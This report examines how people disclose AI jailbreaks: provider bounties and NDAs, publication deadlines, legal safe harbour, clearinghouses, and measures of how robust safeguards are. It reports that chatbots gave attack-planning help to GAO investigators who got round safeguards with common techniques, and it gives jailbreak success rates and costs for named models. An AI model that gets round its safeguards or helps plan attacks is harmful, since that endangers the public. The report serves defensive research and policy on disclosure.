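Anthropic runs a closed bounty for jailbreaks, described in its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026). Participants have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Those Anthropic accepts get free access to a copy of the newest model with its current classifiers, and they can submit reports at any time of year. Anthropic grades the reports against an internal rubric and pays up to $35,000. Participants may tell people about the bounty and their part in it, but they may not describe their jailbreaks to outsiders without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed them.

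If Anthropic turns the student down, or the student won't sign, they can send an email. Anthropic lists one address for jailbreaks in the May 2026 terms of its bounty for software flaws and a different one in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025). So Barton-Cooper and Gleave overstate the problem a little when they write that people outside the bounties have nowhere to disclose a weapons jailbreak safely to developers, but they are right that the student would be relying on goodwill. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports of software flaws within three business days, but it excludes jailbreaks from the scope of both policies, so it's unclear whether the promise covers them. It made a firmer promise in May 2025, when it opened a public form for universal jailbreaks and said it would get in touch within seven days if a submission worked, according to *The potential value of AI safety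 bug bounty programs*.

OpenAI also has a closed bounty for biology. Since July 27, 2026, it has accepted only jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. For the previous model, OpenAI used an NDA that covered every prompt, answer, finding and message. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public Safety Bug Bounty. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* gives two of the company's examples, a model using rude language and a model repeating what a search engine would find. Those exclusions are sensible, but neither program routinely covers serious jailbreaks on subjects other than biology. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a recent universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. Its finder couldn't have submitted it to the biology bounty, and would have needed a private campaign on hacking or one of OpenAI's case-by-case exceptions.

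Google, Meta and SpaceXAI all exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who tried other ways to report them. In Google's products, they could mark an answer as unsafe or fill in a form about illegal content. Google didn't acknowledge the first kind of report and doesn't guarantee any action on the second. Neither option let them describe a technique, only a single bad answer. SpaceXAI asks people to email model problems to its safety address. Barton-Cooper sent the report that got only an automated reply there, but this is his own account of one email, so it can't show how the company treats reports in general.

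| Channel | What it accepts | What the finder agrees to | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, closed bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | An NDA that still applies after a fix | Up to $35,000 |
| Anthropic, open cyber programme | Hacking jailbreaks in Fable 5 | To settle the publication date with Anthropic | None |
| Anthropic, email | Any jailbreak | Nothing in advance | None offered |
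| OpenAI, closed bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biology in GPT-5.6 | An NDA | Up to $50,000 |
| OpenAI, public safety bounty | Jailbreaks only by exception | To show direct harm and a practical fix | Case by case |
| Google, feedback in its products | Single answers | Nothing in advance | None |
| SpaceXAI, email | Any model problem | Nothing in advance | None offered |
| Meta | No jailbreaks | | |

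The student could also try a government body. Providers take government testers seriously. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company responded to a universal jailbreak developed by government red-teamers, making fundamental changes instead of patching that one technique. But those testers had an arrangement with Anthropic, and a stranger's email to an institute may not get the same treatment. Officials can also do much more than pass on a report, as Anthropic learned in June 2026. Even a report sent only to Anthropic might reach them, since the company has promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks.

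Finally, the student could post the jailbreak on X, as many finders do. This takes a minute and gets the student credit, but it also makes the technique available to everyone who wants to build a weapon.

### Why Anthropic treats weapons and hacking differently

Anthropic's open programme for hacking jailbreaks has much looser terms than its closed bounty for biological jailbreaks, where finders can earn $35,000 but have to stay silent. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, finders in the open programme sign no NDA, may publish once they have agreed on a date with Anthropic, and may tell other providers whose models have the same weakness. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports.

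The dates fit Barton-Cooper and Gleave's explanation that outside pressure produced the contrast. Anthropic already had its closed programme in March 2026 and announced the open one on June 30, the day the export controls ended.

There are also practical reasons for more secrecy about weapons. Anthropic gives members of the closed programme a set of harmful questions to test, which it would be foolish to make public, and a published weapons jailbreak could do irreversible damage. These are good reasons to hide the questions, the answers and any technique that still works, but they don't explain why participants can't say when they reported a universal jailbreak and when Anthropic fixed it.

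The lack of payment is a weakness of the open programme. Anthropic has written that people may sell jailbreaks on the black market if they have no legitimate, well-paid way to report them. A channel that offers only credit will appeal to academics and security firms that want to publish, but much less to people who need the money. For ordinary software flaws, OpenAI even has a loyalty scheme that pays regular reporters bigger bonuses, according to Help Net Security.

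### How long to wait before publishing

Publishing a working jailbreak makes it available to all attackers at once, including many who could not have found it themselves. Publishing also pushes the provider to act, warns other providers, and lets outsiders check the provider's claims.

Outsiders could check very little in the dispute over Fable 5. Katie Moussouris says she was the only outside expert to read the research behind the ban (Lyons, 2026, *Feds freaked over Fable 5 after simple 'fix this code' prompt*). Almost everyone else had to trust either Anthropic or unnamed officials. Daily Security Review points out that such claims have no established process comparable to CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws, so companies and researchers end up arguing in public with little evidence on either side.

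Software security has a compromise called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately and publishes it after a fix or an agreed delay. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) used a mathematical model to explain why a deadline helps. A software maker bears only part of its customers' losses, so if nobody threatens to publish, it releases the patch later than would be best for society. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) found that publishing a flaw made the software's maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

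The argument for a deadline applies to jailbreaks too, and the incentive problem is probably worse because many of the victims aren't customers. But the argument holds only if the provider can fix the jailbreak in time.

Suppose a few attackers secretly use a jailbreak and do $10,000 of damage a day. If someone publishes the technique, the damage rises to $200,000 a day until the provider fixes it. For an ordinary jailbreak, the provider could finish a fix in 10 days, but it takes 60 if nobody is pressing it, and it finishes on the last day if there is a deadline. A jailbreak that exposes a flaw in the whole design takes 90 days to fix however hard staff work. (All these numbers are invented.)

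| What the finder does | Total damage, ordinary jailbreak | Total damage, design flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes at once | $2 million | $18 million |
| Publishes after 30 days, fixed or not | $0.3 million | $12.3 million |
| Never publishes | $0.6 million | $0.9 million |

Compared with silence, the deadline halves the damage from the ordinary jailbreak, and the finder never has to publish a technique that still works. But the same deadline makes the damage from the design flaw almost 14 times worse. Ideally, the finder would give the provider more time only when it needs it, but every provider has a reason to say that its fix is difficult, and the finder usually can't tell whether that's true.

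It is also hard to choose when to publish a jailbreak that works on many providers' models. If four providers fix it in 10 days and a fifth needs 90, publishing after 30 days could do nearly as much damage as if nobody had fixed it, because attackers can move to the fifth. The finder has to negotiate with several companies, unlike someone who finds a flaw in a single company's program.

It is also less clear when a jailbreak has been fixed, because a retrained classifier still misses some variations. An attacker who reads the full details after the fix may only have to change the jailbreak slightly, or try it on a model from a provider that never heard about it.

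A provider can keep a jailbreak technique secret only for a limited time. If there is a 2% chance each day that somebody else posts it, the chance that it becomes public is 45% within 30 days and 84% within 90. A provider that needs three months for a proper fix should therefore use a rough one in the meantime, such as a wider safety margin.

Anthropic says a flaw that one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. It has recently used this risk of rediscovery to argue for shorter deadlines, though only for other companies. Its Claude models find flaws in other companies' software, and from January 2027 it will give the makers 30 days to fix serious flaws before it publishes them, down from 90, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. Less serious flaws get 45 days, and flaws that attackers are already using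 get seven. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for software flaws, is also moving from 90 days to 30, but more slowly. It applies the same deadline to all flaws because it argues that severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find them.

People who report problems to Anthropic can't set a deadline. Its security terms require them to wait for the company's written confirmation before they publish, and the closed bounty's NDA sets no date after which participants may describe a fixed jailbreak. Yet Anthropic's argument about rediscovery applies to jailbreaks at least as well as to software, since automated tools now search for them too. A 30-day limit would be long enough for many jailbreaks, since Anthropic can often retrain a classifier within days. That limit would be reckless for a weapons jailbreak that needs a redesign, but Anthropic could make exceptions for those. It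 already says it will agree on a different timetable with makers of hard-to-update software, such as software for critical infrastructure.

People who find a jailbreak and wait to publish it may also get a slower response, because Anthropic rates a hacking jailbreak as less severe if a trusted reporter keeps it secret. Setting a publication deadline would restore some of the urgency.

A finder can also withhold the technique and announce only that they reported a universal jailbreak on a certain date and that the provider hasn't fixed it. This would embarrass the provider without giving attackers a method, although attackers would learn that an unfixed jailbreak exists.

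### The argument over confidentiality agreements

An NDA lets a provider show outsiders things it would otherwise have to hide. Anthropic gives participants in its closed bounty its test questions and sometimes lets them attack classifiers it hasn't launched yet. If participants could post what they learned, Anthropic would have to tell them less, and they would probably find fewer jailbreaks. An NDA also gives the provider some protection against a participant who loses patience and publishes a jailbreak that still works.

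Critics mostly object to how much the agreements cover. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that the agreements keep findings from governments and other developers indefinitely, and that it's legally unclear whether someone who reports a jailbreak to one provider may then warn another. The closed bounty's terms also favor Anthropic, which may use and publish participants' data indefinitely, while participants need its permission to discuss their own work.

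An NDA may also put off skilled people. Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign one to tell a company what is wrong with it, especially when the company may not pay. When OpenAI announced its bounty for GPT-5.5, a commenter on Hacker News wrote that the work was in their area but that the NDA was "a lot to ask". Other commenters pointed out that a participant whose report OpenAI rejects has no recourse and still can't talk about it. Forum comments are weak evidence of how many good testers stay away. Providers could get better evidence by counting how many accepted applicants refuse to sign.

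Researchers who feel badly treated sometimes publish everything. One recently released details of six flaws in Microsoft's products, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave present the case as a warning about companies that make legal threats or break promises to researchers. An NDA would make such revenge riskier for the researcher, but it can also cause the grievance.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower NDA. It would still cover harmful answers and full prompts, but finders could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. They could also tell governments and any other provider whose model has the same weakness. This would keep most of an NDA's benefits, though providers would lose some control over embarrassing news, and a general description might occasionally help an attacker. Those drawbacks seem small compared with the benefit of letting the public know how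 often safeguards fail and how long fixes take.

### Legal protection for testers

Someone who tests a model for weapons jailbreaks usually breaks the provider's usage policy, because the policy forbids the requests whatever the motive. The provider could close their account or, in principle, sue them.

Software companies often offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who look for flaws in good faith and follow the rules. Anthropic makes this promise in its disclosure policy to researchers who don't attach threats or demand payment. But the policy excludes adversarial testing of Anthropic's models, so jailbreakers can't be sure they are protected. OpenAI's bounty page was clearer in 2024. OpenAI didn't pay for reports of problems with its models' behaviour and sent people to a feedback form instead, but its safe harbour covered research on these problems that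 followed the policy.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked AI companies to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. The promise about accounts probably matters more day to day. Few companies will want the publicity of suing a graduate student, but a monitoring system can ban one without anyone at the company knowing what the student was doing.

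It is also the harder promise to keep. If a provider spared every user who claimed to be a researcher, attackers would make the same claim, and bans would no longer slow them down. The provider could instead register testers before they start and give them a separate account for the work, as Anthropic does in its closed bounty. That protects only people the provider has already chosen, not someone who finds a jailbreak during ordinary use. The provider could promise such users that it will review a ban if they report the jailbreak promptly and haven't tried to collect dangerous answers beyond those needed to demonstrate it. Anthropic already sets a similar limit for people who test its software.

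### Reporting once to every provider

In July 2026 an independent researcher who goes by Pliny said he was withholding a technique that worked on all the leading models. The claim is unverified. If it is true, he would have to report the technique to each provider separately, and the first might make him sign an NDA that stops him from contacting the rest. Anthropic's open programme would let him tell the other providers, but only some of them have a suitable channel for reports. Withholding the technique keeps it from attackers for now, but also prevents providers from fixing it before somebody else finds it.

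The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute, has coordinated reports of software security flaws since 1988. It takes a report from a finder, contacts every company whose products have the flaw, helps arrange the fixes, and then publishes an advisory, so no single company can suppress the finding. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a similar system for AI, with standard flaw reports and a way to distribute them to everyone who needs to act.

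Some channels for sharing information about AI flaws already exist. In July 2026 researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of them into CERT/CC's process. The tool is at an early stage, and it won't help if providers ignore the reports. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an agreement that lets its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, share information about jailbreaks with each other. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much members use the agreement. It doesn't help outsiders who haven't yet got a report to any of these companies.

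The US government also has a clearinghouse, at least on paper. According to Anthropic, the executive order of June 2, 2026 established one shared by several agencies, and the company has promised to take part. Anthropic says it is for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, which suggests that it mainly handles software flaws. It might therefore cover jailbreaks that get a model to help with hacking, but probably not those that get it to help with biological weapons.

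Barton-Cooper and Gleave have proposed an independent clearinghouse, which does not exist yet. It would take reports all year from people whose identity it had checked, and rate the reports on a standard scale. It would tell all the affected providers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and set a period of secrecy long enough for a reasonable fix. Afterwards it would help finders publish their work, pay them from a fund that the providers contribute to, and release figures on how long each provider took. It could also store examples of attacks for providers to train their classifiers on, including providers whose models nobody has broken yet.

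This would let the student with the biological jailbreak submit one report instead of sending several emails and signing several NDAs. Someone other than the provider would also decide whether a fix really needs 90 days, whereas a fixed deadline allows the wrong amount of time.

The main danger is a leak. If each of five providers has a 2% chance of leaking the technique before everyone has fixed it, the chance that at least one does is almost 10%. The clearinghouse would also hold a collection of working jailbreaks that any intelligence agency would want to steal. It could reduce the risk of a leak, but not eliminate it, by giving providers only what they need to reproduce the problem and deleting what it no longer needs.

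It would also have to decide what to do when one provider is slow to fix a jailbreak. Waiting for every provider would let one that doesn't care about jailbreaks delay publication forever, but publishing on schedule would give attackers a technique that still works on that provider's model. It could instead publish the provider's name and the number of days the jailbreak has gone unfixed, without the technique. Attackers would learn which model to try, but most of them could probably guess, and customers would learn something they can't find out any other way.

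## Judging whether a provider has done enough

The number of days a jailbreak has gone unfixed is one of several figures that could help customers and regulators compare providers. The effort a provider puts into searching for jailbreaks is a poor substitute. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and government testers still found some themselves. It is more useful to know how hard the safeguards are to break. There is no agreed way to judge that or to compare models, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research institute GovAI.

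### What each measure hides

Testers often report how many hours they needed to find a universal jailbreak. This measure is easy to understand, but it depends heavily on who was searching. Anthropic's testers spent 1,700 hours on its January 2026 classifiers without finding one, whereas the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) broke Fable 5 within hours, according to CNAS. The models differed, but the testers' skills and tools probably did too.

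The dollar price of a jailbreak includes the cost of computing but usually leaves out the attacker's time. If a jailbreak costs $50 in fees and takes a specialist 20 hours at $100 an hour, the fees are about 2% of the total cost. The price also depends on what the provider charges. If two models are equally hard to jailbreak, one that charges a tenth as much per request will look ten times weaker.

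The success rate per attempt doesn't show how likely an attacker is to succeed after many attempts. At Gray Swan's rate of 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons, an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would have a 51% chance of succeeding at least once. At Gemini 4 Neon's 5.7%, the chance would be 95%. But a rate of 1.4% could also mean that an attack always works on a few requests and never works on the rest, in which case trying again wouldn't help.

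Patch lag shows how quickly a provider reacts, but an average can hide the worst cases. If a provider fixes nine jailbreaks in two days each and the tenth takes 100 days, its median is two days, even though the tenth may have done most of the harm. The provider also chooses how to measure the lag, and might count from when staff confirm a report rather than when it arrives, and stop counting when the reported wording fails, even if small variations still work. A jailbreak that nobody reports has no patch lag, so a provider that discourages reports can look fast.

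A provider can score better on all four measures by blocking too much. A model that refused every request would be impossible to jailbreak, so these figures mean little without the share of harmless requests that the safeguards block.

### The price of a jailbreak on four models

FAR.AI's leaderboard of July 2026 compares models by the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and wrote software to combine them. More than 100 million combinations were possible, so it tested 1,000 random ones and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. It used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

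To save money, FAR.AI tested the attacks in three stages, which it describes in *AI Security Leaderboard*. An attack first had to work on at least four of eight requests in an area, and then on at least half of another 24. FAR.AI tested the attacks that passed both stages on all 72 requests and called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of them.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
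|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,000, if one exists |

The two lower prices are averages, which FAR.AI calculated by dividing its spending by the number of jailbreaks it found. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and many of those FAR.AI found were similar, so it also estimated the cost of finding and confirming a single jailbreak in a chosen area. Excluding biology, where no attack was universal on any of the four models, this cost was $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives a price of $24 for hacking with Grok 4.5, while FAR.AI's more careful estimate is $206. The models rank in the same order by either method.

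The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower limit that depends on how many attacks FAR.AI tried. If FAR.AI had tried ten times as many and still found nothing, the limit would have been about $140,000, even though the models would have been no stronger. The shared figure therefore doesn't show that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are equally robust.

Someone picking from the random attacks would have to try about 16 on average to find one that was universal on Grok 4.5 and about 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 1.3 and 2.2 for the expert's attacks. The published prices are therefore too high for an attacker with that expert's judgement, but too low for one who first has to build software like FAR.AI's. The expert mostly did better in the areas where random attacks already did well, which suggests both were exploiting the same weaknesses. A provider could find many of these weaknesses itself by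 running cheap random tests.

The safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are probably stronger for biology than for other topics, though perhaps not as strong as a score of zero implies. FAR.AI used a language model to grade the answers, and when its staff checked a sample by hand, they found that the grader had missed a third of the successful biology jailbreaks. If it missed a third of every attack's successes, even an attack that always worked would score about 67% and fail the 75% test. But the same grader confirmed ten universal biology jailbreaks in the older Grok 4.3, so its misses can't be spread that evenly. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also blocked more than 80% of plain biology requests before the model started to answer, but hardly any plain requests about explosives.

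The leaderboard has other limits. FAR.AI checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct. It tested models only in chat, without tools. It also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, because running them against every model and request would have cost too much. FAR.AI concedes that these attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, so the leaderboard probably overstates the robustness of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the most.

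FAR.AI sent the companies an unredacted version of its paper before publication so they could correct errors, but the paper includes no replies from them. An index from F5 Labs, part of a company that sells security products, gives some independent support for the ranking. In August 2026 it gave Fable 5 a security score of 98.01 and Grok 4.5 a 45.20, the lowest of any model listed. Grok 4.3 had scored 70.28, so its replacement was apparently easier to attack.

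FAR.AI also proposes a Minimal Standard. To meet it, a provider must use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards that prevent anyone from reliably getting dangerous help by using the known jailbreaks in the test set or easily discovered combinations of them. Other providers already use defences that achieve this and have described them publicly, so a provider has little excuse for failing. FAR.AI calls the standard a floor because passing shows only that a provider's safeguards resist common attacks.

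### Hours of expert work

UK AISI measures how long its own experts take to break a model. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, December 2025) gives some of these times. Getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. The time needed to break some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, a 42-fold increase but still less than a working day. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

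Davies also compared models' robustness with their scores on tests of general ability. Differences in ability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in robustness, so a customer can't assume that a provider's most capable model is also its most robust.

The Decoder reports that UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and that it worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had flagged for the test, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't check how well the final version worked because OpenAI had configured it incorrectly, so the public doesn't know whether the updates fixed the problem.

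GPT-5.6 Sol did no better before its launch. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, by the security company Penligent, summarises OpenAI's own account. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, some of them within hours, and they didn't seem to make the model worse at hacking. OpenAI reproduced the attacks and took measures against them, but fixing the reported jailbreaks evidently left others to be found in the next round.

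### Why GPT-5.6 Sol passed one test and failed another

FAR.AI tried 1,500 attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol a few weeks later and found no universal jailbreak. The two results are compatible because the tests differed in several ways.

FAR.AI wrote its attacks in advance and ran the same ones on every model. An expert who spends a day on a single model can refine attacks that almost work. Penligent reports that UK AISI also had extensive inside access, which would have helped it refine its attacks. UK AISI tested long hacking tasks in which the model used tools, whereas FAR.AI asked for answers in a chat. A safeguard that detects dangerous answers may miss a dangerous project whose steps each look harmless.

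The safeguards had also changed between the two tests. UK AISI attacked pre-launch versions, while FAR.AI tested the public model in mid-July, after OpenAI had dealt with the attacks it knew about. Some of UK AISI's jailbreaks might have failed by then.

Someone who copies techniques from the internet would probably fail to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, while a skilled team with a few days would probably succeed. A provider that mainly worries about amateurs could be fairly satisfied with that, but one that worries about intelligence agencies could not. GPT-5.5 shows the same pattern, since FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in it either.

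### The GAO's covert test

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, ran a test closer to what an ordinary criminal might do. In spring 2026, its staff secretly tried to get attack plans from Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (GAO, November 18, 2026) reports that two of the chatbots helped plan a bombing and the other two an attack on the electrical grid. Safeguards intervened on all four platforms, but the investigators got around them with common techniques and had a plan from each in under 12 hours.

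GAO consulted experts and visited sites to check the plans, and judged them largely viable. But one proposed date didn't match any scheduled event, and some answers included inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*. The investigators also contributed their own knowledge and used outside sources.

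FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports Anthropic's objection that GAO hadn't compared the chatbots with a baseline, such as someone planning the same attack without AI. The criticism is fair, because the test shows that the safeguards failed but doesn't measure how much capability an attacker would have gained. GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful. It also agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that nobody should use the results to rank the platforms, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*.

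OpenAI's reply shows how little a per-attempt success rate can reveal. The company reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and apparently found only three that fell short of its policies. By that count, the safeguards worked more than 99% of the time. GAO still got a plan, partly because many of the other responses were harmless on their own.

The investigators used the consumer models available that spring, which Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* lists as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. Some of these names cover several models, so it isn't clear which ones failed. Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 came out later, so the test can't show whether they would do better. OpenAI says its newer GPT-6 Astra refused the prompts that had led to the three bad responses. That is mildly encouraging, but replaying old prompts doesn't test what would happen after a refusal,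 when a person would have tried something else.

SpaceXAI pointed out that GAO had used paid American accounts, which the company considers less risky than free or foreign ones and moderates differently. Moderating accounts according to risk may be a sensible way to reduce false positives. But attackers can pay for accounts too, so a provider should also test the safeguards on its least restricted accounts.

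### What it means to find nothing

A test that finds no universal jailbreak can still set a limit on how common they are. Suppose testers find jailbreaks at an average rate of r per hour. The chance that they find none in T hours is

e^(−rT)

If the rate r were 3/T finds per hour, the chance of finding nothing in T hours would be only about 5%. So after T hours without a find, one can be 95% confident that r is no higher than 3/T. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and FAR.AI used it to calculate its $14,000 limit.

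For Anthropic's 1,700 hours, the limit is 3/1,700 per hour, or about one universal jailbreak every 570 hours. Attackers of equal skill who spent 5,000 hours a month on the same safeguards could expect to find up to about nine a month.

| Hours of testing with no find | Highest plausible rate | Finds that attackers could expect in 5,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | One in 33 hours | Up to 150 |
| 1,700 | One in 570 hours | Up to 9 |
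| 15,000 | One in 5,000 hours | Up to 1 |
| 180,000 | One in 60,000 hours | Up to 0.08 |

Nine a month is the most that the evidence allows, and the true number could be zero. But ruling out a serious problem would take a lot of testing. If attackers spend 5,000 hours every month, the provider would need to test for 180,000 hours without finding a jailbreak to be confident that attackers would find no more than one a year on average. At $100 an hour, that would cost $18 million, and the provider couldn't change the safeguards during the test. Bans and identity checks that cut 5,000 hours of attack to the equivalent of 500 would lower the limit from nine a month to about one.

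The calculation also depends on which jailbreaks count as universal. If the one that got answers to at least six of Anthropic's eight questions counts, the best estimate is about three finds in 5,000 hours, and the upper limit rises from nine to 14.

The least reliable part of the calculation is the assumption that all attackers are equally skilled. The bounty hunters who found no universal jailbreak in Anthropic's two-stage classifiers made 569,000 attempts, so by the rule of three, people like them should need at least 190,000 attempts to find one. That limit doesn't apply to the experts with automated tools, who did find universal jailbreaks. If only 170 of the 1,700 hours came from people as good as the best attackers, the upper limit on the rate of finds for those attackers would be ten times higher, or about 90 in 5,000 hours.

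### Estimating what is left from two teams' results

If a provider has two teams search separately to measure rediscovery, it can also use their results to estimate how many jailbreaks remain. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking and releasing one catch and then counting the marked fish in the next.

Suppose the first team finds 20 jailbreaks and the second finds 15, of which 10 are the same. The second team found 10 of the first team's 20, so it seems to find about half of all jailbreaks. Its 15 should then be about half of the total, which is 30. In general, the estimate is

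N ≈ n₁ · n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that each team found and m is the number that both found. Together the teams found 25 different jailbreaks, so about five remain.

With such small numbers, chance can change the estimate a lot. If the teams had found only seven jailbreaks in common, the estimated total would be 43, with 15 still to find. If they had found 13 in common, it would be 23, with one still to find.

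A more serious problem is that some jailbreaks are much easier to find than others. Suppose there are 10 easy ones and 100 hard ones. Both teams find all the easy ones, but the first finds only 10 of the hard ones and the second only five. Their hard finds will probably have little or no overlap, so they again report 20 and 15 finds with about 10 shared. The formula still gives about 30, but the true total is 110.

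The overlap between two teams' findings can be used to estimate how many jailbreaks exist. Teams that read the same forums and use the same tools will find more of the same jailbreaks than independent teams would, which makes the estimate too low. If one team searches by hand and the other automatically, they may overlap too little, which makes it too high. The teams also have to agree on when two similar attacks count as the same jailbreak. If two similar teams hardly overlap, the provider can be fairly sure that many jailbreaks remain, but a large overlap may only mean that both teams found the easy ones.

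### Turning test results into an estimate of risk

Even a good estimate of how hard a model is to jailbreak doesn't show whether the remaining risk is acceptable. UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* proposes five principles that form a step-by-step plan for evaluating safeguards. Clymer and colleagues (2025) go further and describe a complete safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Engineers write similar documents for nuclear plants and railways.

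The provider first chooses the kinds of attack it worries about and the level of risk it would accept. It then fills in Clymer and colleagues' formula for expected yearly harm, using an unprotected model as the baseline. Next, red-teamers try to get answers to the kinds of questions an attacker would ask, and the provider records how long this takes, including time penalties for bans. It puts that time into the formula and compares the resulting expected harm with the level it would accept.

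Suppose 100 people a year attempt a certain attack, which takes 40 days with an unprotected model. Twenty of them are willing to spend 40 days on it, but only five are willing to spend 70. Anyone who works for long enough has a 1% chance of success, and each successful attack does $1 billion of damage. Without safeguards, the expected harm is $200 million a year. If the red-teamers find that the safeguards add 30 days, only five people persist and the expected harm falls to $50 million. (All these numbers are invented.)

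The provider continues the tests after launch, for example with a permanent bounty, and updates its estimate whenever somebody finds a faster jailbreak. Suppose the provider's limit on expected harm is $60 million a year, and someone publishes a universal jailbreak that removes the whole delay. The expected harm rises by $12.5 million for every month the jailbreak works, so the provider has about 24 days to fix it before the year's total passes the limit. The provider can work out this deadline before launch and check that its staff could meet it. If they couldn't, it should plan to restrict access until the jailbreak is fixed.

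The estimate of attackers' patience is probably the weakest part of the calculation. If ten people rather than five were willing to spend 70 days, the expected harm with safeguards would be $100 million, well over the limit. Red-team exercises can't establish which number is right. The provider also has to guess how many people would attempt an attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they would do. If each guess could be wrong by a factor of three, the estimate of expected harm could be wrong by a factor of 27.

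The red-teamers may also be worse at jailbreaking than the attackers. If the safeguards delay the provider's testers by 30 days but the best attackers by only one, the safety case greatly overstates the delay for those attackers. If attackers keep their jailbreaks secret, the provider won't know to update its estimate and will keep assuming a delay that no longer exists.

Some of the 15 people who give up on this model may switch to another provider's. The safety case would correctly count them as deterred from misusing this model, but their potential victims would be no safer.

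Despite these problems, a provider that publishes its estimates is easier to check than one that only says its safeguards are strong. An outside expert who thinks attackers are twice as patient as the provider assumed can change that estimate and see whether the model still falls within the limit.

### Questions to ask a provider

A customer or regulator who can't run these tests could start by asking:

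- What share of harmful requests must a jailbreak answer before you call it universal?
- Who searched for jailbreaks, for how many hours, and with what tools and inside access?
- Did they test the version that customers use now, including its agents and its least restricted accounts?
- What did they find, and has anyone outside the company confirmed that the fixes work?
- What are your median and longest patch lags, counted from the day a report arrives, and how many reported jailbreaks still work?
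- What share of harmless requests do your safeguards block in the subjects we care about?
- What finding would make you restrict or withdraw the model, and how quickly could you do it?
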